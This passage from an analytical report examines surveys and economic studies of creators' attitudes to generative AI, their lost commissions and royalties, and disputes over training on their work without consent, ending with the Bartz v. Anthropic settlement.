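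The survey's most quotable result is weaker. According to the press release, 78% believe that AI is making creative work feel "soulless". Dezeen's *Designers most likely among creatives to believe AI dulls creativity* reports that the question was whether AI work "often feels homogenised and less likely to connect with audiences" than human work. This wording combines two claims and encourages respondents to agree. A designer who finds AI images repetitive but knows that they sell has no good way to answer.

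The release also puts AI use among designers at just 52%, but it should have said whether that figure and the overall 94% come from the same question. If they do, designers make up at most an eighth of the sample, or about 62 people, even if everybody else uses AI. With so few designers, the 81% in the headline could be off by ten points through chance alone.

Arts graduates are a broader group, since they may earn their living outside the arts. The Strategic National Arts Alumni Project (SNAAP), a nonprofit at the University of Texas at Austin, surveyed more than 2,000 of them from over 100 American colleges in 2025. Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI* (2026) reports that 90% expressed scepticism about AI output, including concerns about copyright, privacy and the environment. Creative Bloq's *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* reports that 52% use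 AI professionally, so at least 42% of the graduates are both sceptics and users. People whose work already relied on digital tools were more likely to have adopted AI. The 90% figure 

groups together different degrees of scepticism, from an illustrator who wants the technology banned to an architect who double-checks its output.

For *AI and Music* (2024), the research firm Goldmedia received about 15,000 responses from members of GEMA and SACEM, the German and French societies that collect royalties for songwriters and composers. Thirty-five per cent had used AI in their music work, 64% thought its risks outweighed its opportunities, and 71% feared that it would stop them making a living from music. The societies are not neutral, since they want AI companies to pay for licences, and GEMA has since sued OpenAI and Suno. The survey also took place before Suno and Udio became well known.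 A newer American survey, BEATL and Adobe's *In Sync* (2026), combines musicians with video creators, marketers and music supervisors in a sample of 1,003, so its totals are a poor guide to musicians' views.

In all of these surveys, people may have taken part because they care about AI. Gallup's workforce surveys are less prone to this problem because Gallup recruits its panel at random and asks about many subjects. Makridis reports in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* that about one in four people in artistic occupations use AI frequently, compared with one in five workers overall. These occupations include producers and art directors as well as painters, and the number of artists on the panel is probably small. Still, if creators rarely used AI while everyone else embraced it, people in artistic occupations should report less frequent use than workers overall.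 The Gallup figures therefore count against the idea that users and objectors are simply separate groups.

### Game developers from 2024 to 2026

The Game Developers Conference (GDC), a trade event in San Francisco, surveys the games industry every year and since 2024 has asked about both the use and the effects of generative AI. The figures come from GDC's *2024 State of the Game Industry* (2024), its summary of the 2025 survey (GDC, 2025), and its *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026).

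- In 2024, 31% used generative AI themselves, 18% thought its impact on the industry would be negative, and 21% thought it would be positive.
- In 2025, 36% used it, 30% called its impact negative, and 13% called it positive.
- In 2026, 36% used it, 52% called its impact negative, and 7% called it positive.

Personal use did not change between 2025 and 2026, and the share whose companies used generative AI stayed at 52%, but opinion became much more negative. The share who saw a mixed impact fell from 51% to 30%, and the negative share rose by almost the same amount, which suggests that people with mixed views turned against the technology.

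Part of the rise from 18% to 30% may reflect a change in wording, because in 2024 GDC asked what impact generative AI "will have", while the later results concern the impact it "is having". For 2026, GDC rewrote the survey and tried to reach more kinds of worker. It warns that reliable comparisons between years will not be possible until 2027, although it prints the three negative figures side by side.

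A different mix of jobs cannot explain the jump to 52%, however. Designers and writers (63% negative), programmers (59%) and visual and technical artists (64%) made up 55% of the 2026 sample. For the total to be 52%, about 40% of everyone else must have been negative. Even without these three groups, then, the 2026 sample would have been more negative than the whole 2025 sample. Other changes in the sample could still account for some of the rise.

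Game developers' opinion of generative AI has almost certainly worsened, though how much and why are less clear. The share of respondents who had lost a job in the previous year rose from 11% to 17% between the two surveys, and people in a shrinking industry may judge any labour-saving technology more harshly.

### The surveys side by side

| Survey | Sample | Recruitment | Who counts as a creator | Question | Result |
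|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 378, mostly in the US | Convention, artists' contacts and social media, with a portfolio check for most | Professional visual artists and anyone with income from visual art | Attitude to generative AI; use at work | 99% dislike it; 85% never use it |
| Adobe, online creators | Over 16,000 in eight countries | Through The Harris Poll | People who earn money from content they publish several times a month | Role of creative AI in their work, among those who have tried it | 75% integrated or essential |
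| Adobe, creatives | Nearly 2,000 in the US, UK and Japan | Through a research firm, without people unfamiliar with AI | Designers, illustrators, photographers, video professionals and independent creators | Several questions on use and attitudes | 10% in the firmly sceptical group |
| Uppbeat | 1,792 | Uppbeat's own community | Video makers, podcasters, freelancers, hobbyists and others | Which uses of AI are acceptable | 59.4% technical help; 6.7% fully generated content |
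| Epidemic Sound, via Net Influencer | 3,000 in the UK and US | Online interviews by Sapio Research | Professional content creators | Use of AI tools | 94% use them; 30% make fully generated content |
| DIGIT Lab | 500 in the UK | Not stated | Professionals in the creative sector | Use of AI; whether its output is true creativity | 94% use it; 11% say yes |
| SNAAP, via Hyperallergic | Over 2,000 in the US | Graduates of more than 100 colleges | People with arts and design degrees | Professional use; views of AI output | About half use it; 90% sceptical |
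| GEMA and SACEM | About 15,000 | The societies' own members | Members of the two rights societies | Use in music work; risks against opportunities | 35% have used it; 64% see more risk |
| GDC | Over 2,300, 54% in the US | Industry professionals, 55% of whom had attended the conference | Anyone in the games industry, including business staff | Use at work; impact on the industry | 36% use it; 52% negative |

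### What "using" and "accepting" AI can mean

The surveys mix four things: using AI at all, using it for the core creative work, accepting work made entirely by AI, and approving of the AI industry. A creator who uses AI can still reject the other three.

Use of any kind ranges from 15% among the 378 artists to 94% in two of the British and American samples, partly because the surveys worded the question differently. DIGIT Lab counted AI "in some part" of the process, which can include a spelling suggestion or an automatic caption, while GDC asked about generative AI tools as part of the job. Use also varies by type of job. In the 2026 GDC survey, 30% of people at game studios used generative AI, compared with 58% at publishers, support companies and marketing firms, so figures for "the games industry" overstate use among the people who draw and write the games.

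In game development, the one trade with detailed figures, workers use generative AI much less for core creative work than for other tasks. Among those who used it, 81% did so for research or brainstorming, 47% for emails and other daily tasks, 19% (about 7% of all respondents) to generate assets such as characters or scenery, and 5% (about 2% of all respondents) for features that players encounter. One solo developer in the survey said they could not compete without AI but refused to put any of its output in their game.

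Which tasks count as the core of creative work is open to dispute. In Adobe's survey of creatives, respondents most often named brainstorming as a task that needs a great deal of creativity, yet 83% of those who brainstorm use AI for it, compared with 65% for organising files. Uppbeat's respondents accepted AI for ideas nearly as often as for technical help, but rejected it for the finished product. Many creators seem to object to using AI for the work an audience will see or hear, but not for ideas. Adobe's *How AI is redistributing creative work* (2026), which draws on job adverts and a survey of 1,433 creatives, describes a related change at work, from producing first versions towards choosing and directing.

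Few creators accept fully generated work as equal to their own. The figures from Uppbeat (6.7%) and DIGIT Lab (11%) are close, even though the two surveys' questions and samples differ. Epidemic Sound found that a larger share, 30%, make such content, but those creators may be filling a social media feed without thinking of the result as art.

Approval of the industry is the hardest of the four to measure from these surveys, because most of the questions concern tools and jobs. Views on consent to training are the nearest substitute. In Adobe's Pragmatic Middle, 86% said that AI had been positive for their work and 92% said that companies should not train AI on artists' work without consent, so at least 78% of the group held both views. A visual artist in Ukraine told GDC, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired."

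### Which creators are most hostile

Illustrators and other visual artists are the most consistently hostile to AI. They reject it almost unanimously in the survey by Jiang and colleagues, and visual artists were also warier than other creatives in SNAAP's interviews. Among the main game-making jobs in 2026, visual and technical artists had the largest share of negative views. Even in Adobe's survey, American illustrators were the least excited of the four professions, at 42%. Shared bias is unlikely to explain this agreement, since Adobe sells AI tools and the other findings include work by researchers who sympathise with artists.

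Younger creators were also warier of AI than older ones in these surveys. Only 39% of American creative professionals aged 18 to 24 were excited about AI in Adobe's survey, compared with 54% of those aged 25 to 34. In Uppbeat's survey, 59.2% of 16- to 24-year-olds disliked heavy AI use by their peers, more than in any other age group. In 2025, 28% of game developers aged 18 to 34 used generative AI, compared with 47% of those over 55, according to GamesBeat's *GDC survey reveals a rocky year of layoffs and AI skepticism*. Young American adults in general are also gloomy about AI, so the pattern may have more to do with age than with being a creator.

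Survey results for designers conflict. DIGIT Lab found that designers in Britain were more sceptical than writers and journalists, but American graphic designers were the most excited profession in Adobe's survey. DIGIT Lab's inclusion of fashion and architectural designers may partly explain the difference. There is even less evidence on novelists and screenwriters, because these surveys either leave them out or group them with journalists and game designers.

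People who earn money from online content and people on the business side are the least hostile to generative AI. In Adobe's survey, 62.5% of creators who earn money from their work were excited about AI. Executives and business staff in games were more likely than others to call its impact positive, but only 19% of them did.

The order of these groups is more certain than any of the percentages, because it recurs in surveys with different sponsors and methods. The share of illustrators who reject AI could be far below 99% and far above Adobe's 25%. To narrow that range, researchers would need to survey a random sample of working illustrators, drawn from something like tax or union records, and ask separately about background removal, brainstorming and finished pictures.

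## Lost commissions and income: what creators fear and what has been measured

Illustrators are the creators most hostile to generative AI, and a chatbot can now make rough versions of the work they sell in seconds. The simplest explanation for their hostility is that AI costs them money. Nearly half of the illustrators in a recent British survey said they had lost work to AI, but American data show no clear fall in artists' earnings.

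### How AI can reduce a creator's income

Creators lose income most directly when a client uses AI instead of hiring them. A café owner who would have paid €400 for a menu illustration generates one with ChatGPT instead, and the illustrator never hears of the job. Most generated pictures probably don't replace a commission, since hardly anybody would have hired a painter for a joke birthday card. But people generate so many that even a tiny rate of substitution would matter. Nobody has measured the true rate. If Fry's figure of 1.5 billion ChatGPT images a week is right, and one image in 100,000 replaced paid work, creators would be losing 15,000 commissions a week.

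AI can also make the remaining work pay worse. For example, a designer might charge €300 for a ten-hour job, or €30 an hour. A client who has seen how quickly AI works might then offer only €200. If AI halves the designer's time, the hourly rate rises to €40, but the designer needs 50% more jobs to earn the same total. If the client supplies an AI-generated picture that takes eight hours to redraw properly, the rate falls to €25.

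Musicians can also lose income without any client replacing them with AI. Streaming services pay them from a shared pool, so royalties for AI songs leave less for everyone else.

### What AI songs take from a royalty pool

Spotify, Apple Music and several other services divide royalties pro rata, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* explains. Each artist's share of the money equals the artist's share of all streams:

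payment = pool × (the artist's streams ÷ all streams)

Suppose the pool for one month is €1 million and listeners play 100 million songs, 3 million of them AI-generated. The AI songs receive €30,000, and human artists share the remaining €970,000. A singer who would have earned €1,000 gets €970. The loss is the same whether people played the AI songs instead of human ones or in addition to them, as long as the pool stays the same size.

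The 3% in this example is the upper end of what Deezer, a French streaming service, finds among its own listeners. In April 2026, Deezer said AI songs made up less than 3% of streams but 44% of new uploads, or about 75,000 tracks a day, according to SoundGuys' *Nearly half of all new music uploaded to Deezer is AI-generated* (2026). Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that up to 85% of streams of AI songs on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of all streams. Fraudsters upload large numbers of songs and have bots play them to collect the royalties.

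At those rates, 2.55 million of the 3 million AI streams in the example would be fake, as would 5.45 million streams of other songs. The payments then depend on which streams the service counts.

| Streams that count | AI songs | Fake streams of other songs | Genuine streams of other songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All streams | €30,000 | €54,500 | €915,500 |
| All except fake streams of AI songs | €4,600 | €55,900 | €939,500 |
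| Genuine streams only | €4,900 | €0 | €995,100 |

Once the service excludes the fake streams of AI songs, the singer loses less than €5 of the €1,000. In this example, fraud involving other songs costs honest musicians more than AI songs do.

Deezer excludes the streams it identifies as fraudulent from royalty payments, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer* (2026). It also keeps fully AI-generated songs out of its recommendations and editorial playlists (Deezer, 2025), so its listeners may hear fewer of them than listeners elsewhere. In April 2026 it was the only streaming service publishing such numbers. Musicians would lose more on a service that catches less fraud, which is the fear behind the "Say No To Suno" letter from artists' rights groups.

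The number of uploads doesn't directly affect the royalty pool, because a song that nobody plays earns nothing. AI songs also don't seem to have discouraged other musicians from uploading. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, cites Deezer's estimate for April 2025 of about 20,000 AI tracks a day, or 18% of uploads. That leaves about 91,000 other tracks a day, and the same calculation for April 2026 gives about 95,000.

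In December 2024, CISAC, the international confederation of royalty-collecting societies, forecast a much larger loss. It estimated that 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of the revenue of people who work in film and television would be at risk by 2028, with a combined loss of €22 billion over five years. The forecast assumes that AI music will by then take about a fifth of streaming revenue. In the €1 million example, AI songs would get €200,000, nearly seven times what they would get at Deezer's present share with every fake stream counted. The share could still grow that much, but nobody has yet measured losses on this scale. CISAC's members also have an interest in showing that AI companies should pay for licences.

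### What creators say they have lost

In a 2026 survey by the Association of Illustrators, which represents illustrators in Britain, 46% of 549 respondents said they had lost work because a client chose to use generative AI. The survey led to headlines such as Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026). The 46% includes people who lost only one job.

*AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), a summary by the Beijing newspaper 新京报 of an article in the trade magazine The Bookseller, gives figures for illustrators who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate how much. More than half put their loss over the previous 12 months at £2,500 or more, four in ten at £5,000 or more, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. These are serious sums for a freelancer, but the figures leave out illustrators who didn't know whether they had lost work or couldn't estimate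 the amount.

Many respondents also found that their remaining work had become worse. Thirty-one per cent had been pressured to accept lower fees and 27% to deliver faster. Sixty-two per cent had received AI-generated images from clients as part of a brief, and 36% had been asked to copy, alter or redraw one. Comic artists reported losing jobs to AI and being hired to fix what it had drawn, according to *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026).

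The respondents chose to take part. The Association of Illustrators' online questionnaire, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, asked people to share the link widely and said the answers would support campaigning and talks with government. It also invited illustrators whom AI had not affected, but they had less reason to spend ten minutes on it. If illustrators who had lost work were twice as likely to answer as the rest, their true share would be about 30%.

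The overall figure of 46% also depends on the mix of respondents. Sixty per cent of those who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work, compared with 36% of the others. To produce that overall figure, about 42% of the sample must have placed themselves in such a group. If only 20% of British illustrators would describe themselves that way, the same rates would give a total of 41%.

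The corresponding figure for 2025 was 32%. Two years before the latest survey, a quarter of the illustrators and a third of the translators who answered a Society of Authors questionnaire had lost work to AI, according to The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*. The samples were different, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but losses have probably become more common because clients can use the image generators of 2026 for more jobs than those of 2023.

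More than half of the illustrators in the 2026 survey said their income from illustration had fallen over the past year. In its report, the association warns against blaming all of this on AI, since the economy is weak and clients have been cutting creative budgets for years. One contributor to Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration* remembers book covers paying around £450 fifteen years ago and now gets offers of £350, but image generators have existed for only the last few of those years.

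More novelists expect generative AI to reduce their income than say it already has. Collett (2025) surveyed 258 published novelists in Britain for *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel*. According to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 39% said that generative AI had already reduced their income, 85% expected it to do so in future, and 51% thought AI was likely to replace their work as fiction writers entirely. Some of the lost income came from other jobs that support their fiction. A novelist who pays the rent by writing company brochures can lose that work to ChatGPT and may then have to stop writing novels, even if the novels sell as well as before.

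A survey of British photographers shows how hard it is to estimate lost income from reports of lost jobs. About 600 of the Association of Photographers' 3,000 members replied, and 58% of them had lost commissioned work to generative AI. Their losses averaged around £34,900 each, up from £14,400 a year before, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026). Yet PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that respondents' income rose 10% over the same year.

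The photographers may have replaced the lost jobs with others, or counted commissions they had only hoped to win. The respondents may also differ between the two years, because photographers who leave the profession also leave the association and stop answering its surveys. A photographer could report losing £34,900 of work to AI and still earn more than the year before.

Creators who use AI have not gained much either. In a survey of 1,033 creatives by Envato, which sells design templates and AI tools, 58% used AI every day but only one in four reported any financial benefit (May, 2026, *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*). This would fit a collective trap, in which competition forces freelancers to pass the savings on to clients.

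### What happened on freelance platforms

Surveys depend on creators knowing why a client left. Researchers can avoid this problem by using job records, but then they have to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed at the same time.

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) studied about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for short remote jobs. It compared writers and editors, whose work ChatGPT can do, with freelancers in less affected fields such as data entry, before and after ChatGPT came out. If writers' jobs fell by 7% and other freelancers' jobs by 5%, for instance, the study would attribute the difference of 2 percentage points to ChatGPT. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the right answer only if both groups would have followed the same trend without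 AI.

Writers had 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than expected from the comparison. After DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out, freelancers in design and image work had 2.1% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less. Because the two results are similar for different products and different workers, they are unlikely to be a coincidence.

The average loss was about $10 a month, or 5.2% of the roughly $200 that the average freelancer in the study earned on the site. But that average can combine many people who lost nothing with a few who lost a regular client. The data end in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. *Is generative AI a job killer?*, the researchers' summary of their work for Brookings, notes that the decline was still growing then. The estimate is probably too low because the study included only freelancers who still had an active profile in April 2023, and so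 missed anyone who had given up and closed their account. The study also didn't cover jobs outside Upwork, where some freelancers may have made up the loss.

Freelancers with the best records lost more than others in the same field, perhaps because AI lets less skilled rivals produce work that is nearly as good at a lower price. This is evidence against the common view that AI mainly threatens beginners.

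In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu counted job adverts on a large freelancing site and found a much larger effect. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, adverts for writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21% compared with adverts for jobs that depend more on manual skills. Image generators reduced adverts for image work by 17%. The remaining adverts were for more complex jobs and offered higher pay.

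Adverts can fall by 21% while jobs per freelancer fall by 2%, because many adverts never lead to a hire and many jobs come from earlier clients. The clients who stopped advertising may have had the simplest and cheapest jobs, which would explain why average pay in the remaining adverts went up.

### What happened when a stock-image site let AI pictures in

The study closest to the illustrators' fears, *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025), followed more than 3 million images by about 62,000 artists on one of the largest websites that sell ready-made images. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI-generated images if sellers labelled them, and the policy took effect about six months later. The site kept AI images out of its news and editorial content, including pictures that feature real brands. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare searches such as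 "tennis ball", where AI images could compete, with searches for brands such as Starbucks, where they could not.

After AI images arrived, sales of images made without AI were just under a third lower than the comparison predicted. The researchers estimated effects on the logarithm of sales, where a coefficient b means a change of e^b − 1. For images made without AI, b was −0.379, and e^−0.379 is about 0.68, so sales fell by about 32%. Sales of all images together rose by about 48%. (The paper's introduction puts the rise at 39%, but this is the coefficient of 0.390 read directly as a percentage.)

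Buyers therefore treated AI images as substitutes, bought more images overall, and got a slightly better and more varied selection. The title of Waikar (2025), *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, is a fair summary for artists who kept working without AI. Prices on the site are uniform and did not change with the new policy, so these artists could not keep their customers by charging less. They receive 33% of the price of each image, or $1 under a $30 subscription that covers ten images, and lose that payment whenever a buyer chooses an AI image instead of one of theirs.

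The number of artists who supplied images made without AI fell by about 22%, and the number of such images fell by about 20%. Some of those artists had switched to making AI images on the same site, so the 22% figure overstates how many people lost their business. Those who left tended to make lower-quality images. On Upwork, by contrast, top freelancers lost most. Pricing may explain the difference, since a high-rated copywriter charges extra for a reputation, while every picture on this site costs the same.

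AI images took over almost completely in some small markets for unusual subjects, where few artists had previously found it worthwhile to make pictures. Artists who work without AI kept more of the market for pictures of people, partly because the site requires a signed release from anyone who appears in a picture.

The number of artists supplying images made without AI fell by about 16% between the announcement and the arrival of AI images, before any labelled AI pictures could compete with theirs on the site. Those who left may have expected their sales to collapse, moved to other work because image generators were already cutting demand elsewhere, or left in protest. Sales data cannot distinguish between these reasons.

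Similar withdrawals happened on sites where artists mostly show their work. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, a large Japanese site for manga-style art. After a well-known image generator launched, illustrators who did not adopt AI uploaded fewer pictures, especially of characters that AI users also favoured, such as those from Pokémon. Comic artists cut back less. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the need to keep a style consistent between panels, which image generators did badly at the time.

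Lin's *Hiding From Generative AI* found that digital artists on DeviantArt published 21% fewer works than makers of physical crafts after the site added its own image generator in November 2022. DeviantArt also used members' art as training data unless they objected, so some of those artists may have published less to protect their work from copying, not because they had lost sales. Neither study measured income.

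### What has happened to artists' earnings overall

National statistics are less alarming. In the analysis he summarises for Gallup, Makridis compared artistic occupations that language models could affect more with those they could affect less. He used a published index that estimates the share of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or help with. Composers and music directors score about 0.70, special effects artists and animators 0.54, actors 0.18 and dancers 0.04. If AI were already reducing artists' pay, earnings in the high-scoring occupations should have fallen behind those in the low-scoring ones after 2022.

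Employer payroll data from 2017 to 2024 show that earnings in occupations more exposed to generative AI moved much like earnings in less exposed ones. The estimated effect was slightly positive but too small to distinguish from zero. In a household survey that also covers freelancers, artists in exposed occupations earned modestly more in 2023, but some of that gain disappeared in 2024. The employment results are less reassuring, because some highly exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) calls the employment evidence "more mixed" because it depends on how he runs the comparison.

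Working hours changed more clearly than pay. Artists in exposed occupations worked longer from 2022 onwards, which lowers their hourly pay if their income stays the same. AI may explain some of the increase in hours, for instance if clients expect more versions of every design. But ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so it cannot explain any increase earlier that year.

The study is of limited use for illustrators because its index measures what language models can do, while the main threat to illustrators comes from image generators. Its data also stop in 2024. In the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, Makridis writes that the results should not reassure anyone that there is no risk, and that harm may appear in contracts and bargaining before it appears in wages.

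Adobe's newer *How AI is redistributing creative work* reports that American job adverts for creative professionals increased over six months. These adverts are mostly for employees, so they provide little evidence about freelance illustrators.

### How heavy losses and steady averages can both be real

Average income can rise even when some workers suffer large losses. Imagine an occupation with 100 people: 70 employees earning £35,000 each, 20 established freelancers earning £30,000, and 10 newcomers earning £10,000. The employees then get a 3% rise, the established freelancers' income stays the same, and the newcomers lose half of theirs to AI. Average income in the occupation still rises by 0.7%, from £31,500 to £31,735.

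Earnings statistics also miss people who leave the profession or never get into it. Statisticians classify workers by the job they do, so an illustrator who takes a job in a shop soon stops counting as an artist, and the average covers only those who remain. A graduate who never gets a first commission isn't counted among illustrators either. Trade associations mostly survey working professionals, so they miss many of these people too.

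Surveys can exaggerate losses to AI through self-selection, and also because respondents have to guess why they lost work. An illustrator whose client stops sending work may blame AI when the client has run out of money. Surveys also miss some losses, because a client who generates a picture seldom tells the illustrator who would otherwise have drawn it.

The job and sales records are the best evidence here because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI and they cover individual jobs and images, where substitution takes place. They show losses in the work that AI can most easily do, from a few per cent of freelancers' earnings in the first months to about a third of sales for stock images made without AI. But stock images are easy to replace, since buyers need a suitable picture and rarely care who made it. An illustrator with a recognisable style and loyal clients has more protection,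 so the figure for stock images is a poor estimate for illustration as a whole.

### Whether losing work makes creators hostile

Creators who lose money to AI may dislike it for other reasons. No published study seems to have followed creators over time to see whether those who lose work become more hostile to AI than those who don't. The available evidence, from surveys that asked about lost work and attitudes to AI at the same time, suggests some connection.

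In Adobe's survey of creatives, 56% of the firmly sceptical group said AI had been negative, while most of the undecided "Pragmatic Middle" called it positive for their work. This fits the idea that harm leads to hostility, but the hostility may have come first, since someone who detests AI is more likely to blame it for a bad year and less likely to learn to profit from it.

Hostility to generative AI is also more widespread than loss of work or income. Almost all of the 378 visual artists disliked generative AI, but only about half had seen their income suffer. In the Association of Illustrators survey, 98% wanted AI companies to ask permission before training on copyrighted pictures, more than twice the share who had lost a job to AI. If creators who have lost nothing so far oppose AI because of income, it is because they expect to lose some. That expectation may be why some artists left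 the stock-image site before AI pictures arrived, and the novelists' answers suggest that many more creators expect a loss than have had one.

Some artists feel threatened by generative AI without being hostile to it, such as those with mixed feelings in the survey by Lovato and colleagues. Lost work probably explains much of the anger among people who have lost clients, and fear of losing work explains some of the rest. Neither explains why so many creators who still have their clients regard the technology as wrong.

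### The cinema musicians of 1930

Creators have condemned a popular technology before. In the mid-1920s, roughly 20,000 musicians accompanied silent films in American cinemas. *The Jazz Singer* made films with recorded sound a sensation in 1927, and cinema owners soon found they could dismiss their orchestras. The American Federation of Musicians responded with a newspaper campaign that cost more than $500,000. Its advertisements showed robots playing instruments and urged the public to demand live players instead of "canned music".

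Attendance rose anyway while cinemas installed loudspeakers, and within a few years most of the musicians' jobs were gone. Hollywood hired some players to record soundtracks, but one studio orchestra could now supply thousands of cinemas.

The case of sound film shows that a technology can be very popular and still ruin the people it replaces. Audiences bought tickets to hear the actors speak, not because they wanted musicians dismissed, and in small towns the recorded orchestra often replaced a single pianist. Ticket sales therefore didn't measure musicians' losses, just as ChatGPT's user count doesn't measure those of illustrators.

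The example of the cinema musicians is weaker evidence about where AI will lead. A cinema owner could replace a whole orchestra with one machine, while most creative jobs combine tasks that AI does well with others that it does badly. Many musicians would also have lost their jobs anyway in the Depression, which began in 1929. The union had jobs to defend, but its members may also have believed what its advertisements said about art, so the campaign doesn't prove that their complaints about soulless music were only about wages. The same uncertainty applies to illustrators today.

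In 1942 the musicians' union stopped its members from making records, and by late 1944 the major record companies had agreed to pay a fee on each disc into a fund for live performances. The strike worked because the companies needed new recordings from the striking musicians. Illustrators have less leverage because AI companies have already trained their models on pictures the artists put online years ago.

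## Training on creators' work without permission

An illustrator with plenty of clients can still object to generative AI, because an AI company may have built its image generator partly from the illustrator's drawings without asking. Most freelancers accept losing jobs to people who draw better or charge less as ordinary competition, but in this case the illustrator has helped make the competitor without being paid. Karla Ortiz, a concept artist and one of the plaintiffs in the 2023 class action, told a US Senate subcommittee that generative AI "uniquely consumes and exploits the innovation of others". *The Global Creative Community Stands Unified Against Unchecked AI Use*, a collection of creators' statements from Copyright Alliance, a group that lobbies for copyright owners, includes her testimony.

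### Consent, credit and payment

Creators who make this complaint usually want consent, credit and payment. Consent means being able to refuse before a company trains on their work. Credit means that people who see the output can find out whose work went into it, and payment means a share of the money made from the model.

A law can give creators one of these without the others. In December 2025, an Indian government department proposed letting AI companies train on anything they can lawfully access if they pay into a fund for rights holders, who would have no right to refuse. Under an opt-out system, creators can refuse, but only if they know about the system and act in time, and companies owe them nothing for work they don't opt out. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes both approaches.

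Credit is the hardest to provide, because training leaves no record of which pictures influenced a particular output. Without credit, illustrators can lose work as well as recognition, since clients often find them through the name next to a picture.

Each creator would probably receive little if companies spread payment over everything they used. Suppose they paid €1 billion a year for 2 billion pictures, roughly the number of English-captioned pictures in the collection behind the first Stable Diffusion. Each picture would earn 50 cents, and an artist with 500 pictures online would get €250 a year, less than the price of one menu illustration.

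Creators object most strongly when a model imitates a named artist. In 2022, a student used 32 pictures by the American illustrator Hollie Mengert to adapt Stable Diffusion to her style, and put the result online under her name without asking her. She could not have given permission for many of the pictures anyway, because clients such as Disney owned the rights. Images that imitate Mengert compete with her under her own name, whereas a generated fantasy castle draws a little on thousands of artists. Lovato and colleagues list such impersonation among the harms that artists face.

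Copyright law does little to stop people from imitating an artist's style. It protects the particular way someone expresses an idea, but not methods or concepts. A painter may therefore work in another painter's style, and someone using an image generator generally may too, unless the result is too close to a specific picture. This helps explain why artists' lawsuits focus on the copying of pictures for training, even when the imitation upsets the artists most.

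### How many creators object

Some creators object to secret training without seeing AI as a threat. In the survey by Lovato and colleagues, 80% of the artists agreed that companies should have to disclose in detail which art they train on, and 62% agreed that AI models threaten art workers, so at least 18% wanted disclosure without agreeing that AI is a threat.

About half of these artists said they needed no compensation for the use of their work. The most common choice, at 23%, was that they did not need to profit from their art but did not want for-profit companies to profit from it either. They were divided over who should own the output, with 41% agreeing that it should belong to the artists whose work it drew on and 39% that it should belong to the user. The sample combined easy-to-reach volunteers with a commercial survey panel. Image generators have improved a great deal since the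 survey, so artists might answer differently now.

A British consultation drew a more one-sided response. The government asked the public about copyright and AI between December 2024 and February 2025, and said that it preferred to let companies train on published work unless the owner opted out. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gives the preferences of the 10,112 people and organisations that replied through its online survey:

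- 88% wanted to require licences in all cases.
- 7% wanted to leave the law alone.
- 3% backed the government's opt-out plan.
- 0.5% wanted to allow training with no opt-out.

Campaigns accounted for some of this support. Just under a third of all responses, including those sent by email, followed templates that interested organisations had circulated. Even if every template response had come through the online survey and backed licences, about 81% of the remaining online responses would still have backed them. Respondents chose to take part, and many were creators, so the 88% does not describe the British public or even all British creators. Most respondents from technology companies preferred one of the two exceptions.

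The response did affect policy. In March 2026, the government announced that the opt-out was no longer its preferred plan, though it proposed no new law in its place. In October, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the committee responsible for culture, complained in a letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), that ministers had still not said what they would do.

Thom Yorke of Radiohead, the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro and the actor Julianne Moore were among thousands who signed a statement against unlicensed training in October 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. The statement called such training a threat to creators' livelihoods, so people may have signed because of consent, income or both. More than 1,000 British musicians later released an album of recordings of empty studios to protest against the opt-out plan. The objection therefore extends well beyond struggling freelancers, but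 a list of signatories doesn't measure what share of creators agree.

In the "Say No To Suno" letter of February 2026, signatories including the heads of several artists' and songwriters' organisations likewise objected both to training on musicians' work without permission and to the dilution of royalties. They called Suno a "brazen smash and grab" platform, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Artist representatives launch ‘Say No To Suno’ campaign*.

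Creators who want to be asked before AI is trained on their work probably outnumber those who are hostile to AI itself, since even most of the cautious AI users in Adobe's survey wanted to be asked.

### What the Anthropic settlement paid for

The largest payment to creators so far came from a case about pirated books. In 2024, the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries and had also bought and scanned printed books.

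In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that using legally acquired books to train AI was fair use, but that Anthropic's use of pirated copies was not, according to Record of Record's *Bartz v. Anthropic fairness hearing*. That left a dispute mainly about how Anthropic had obtained the books, which the company settled for $1.5 billion.

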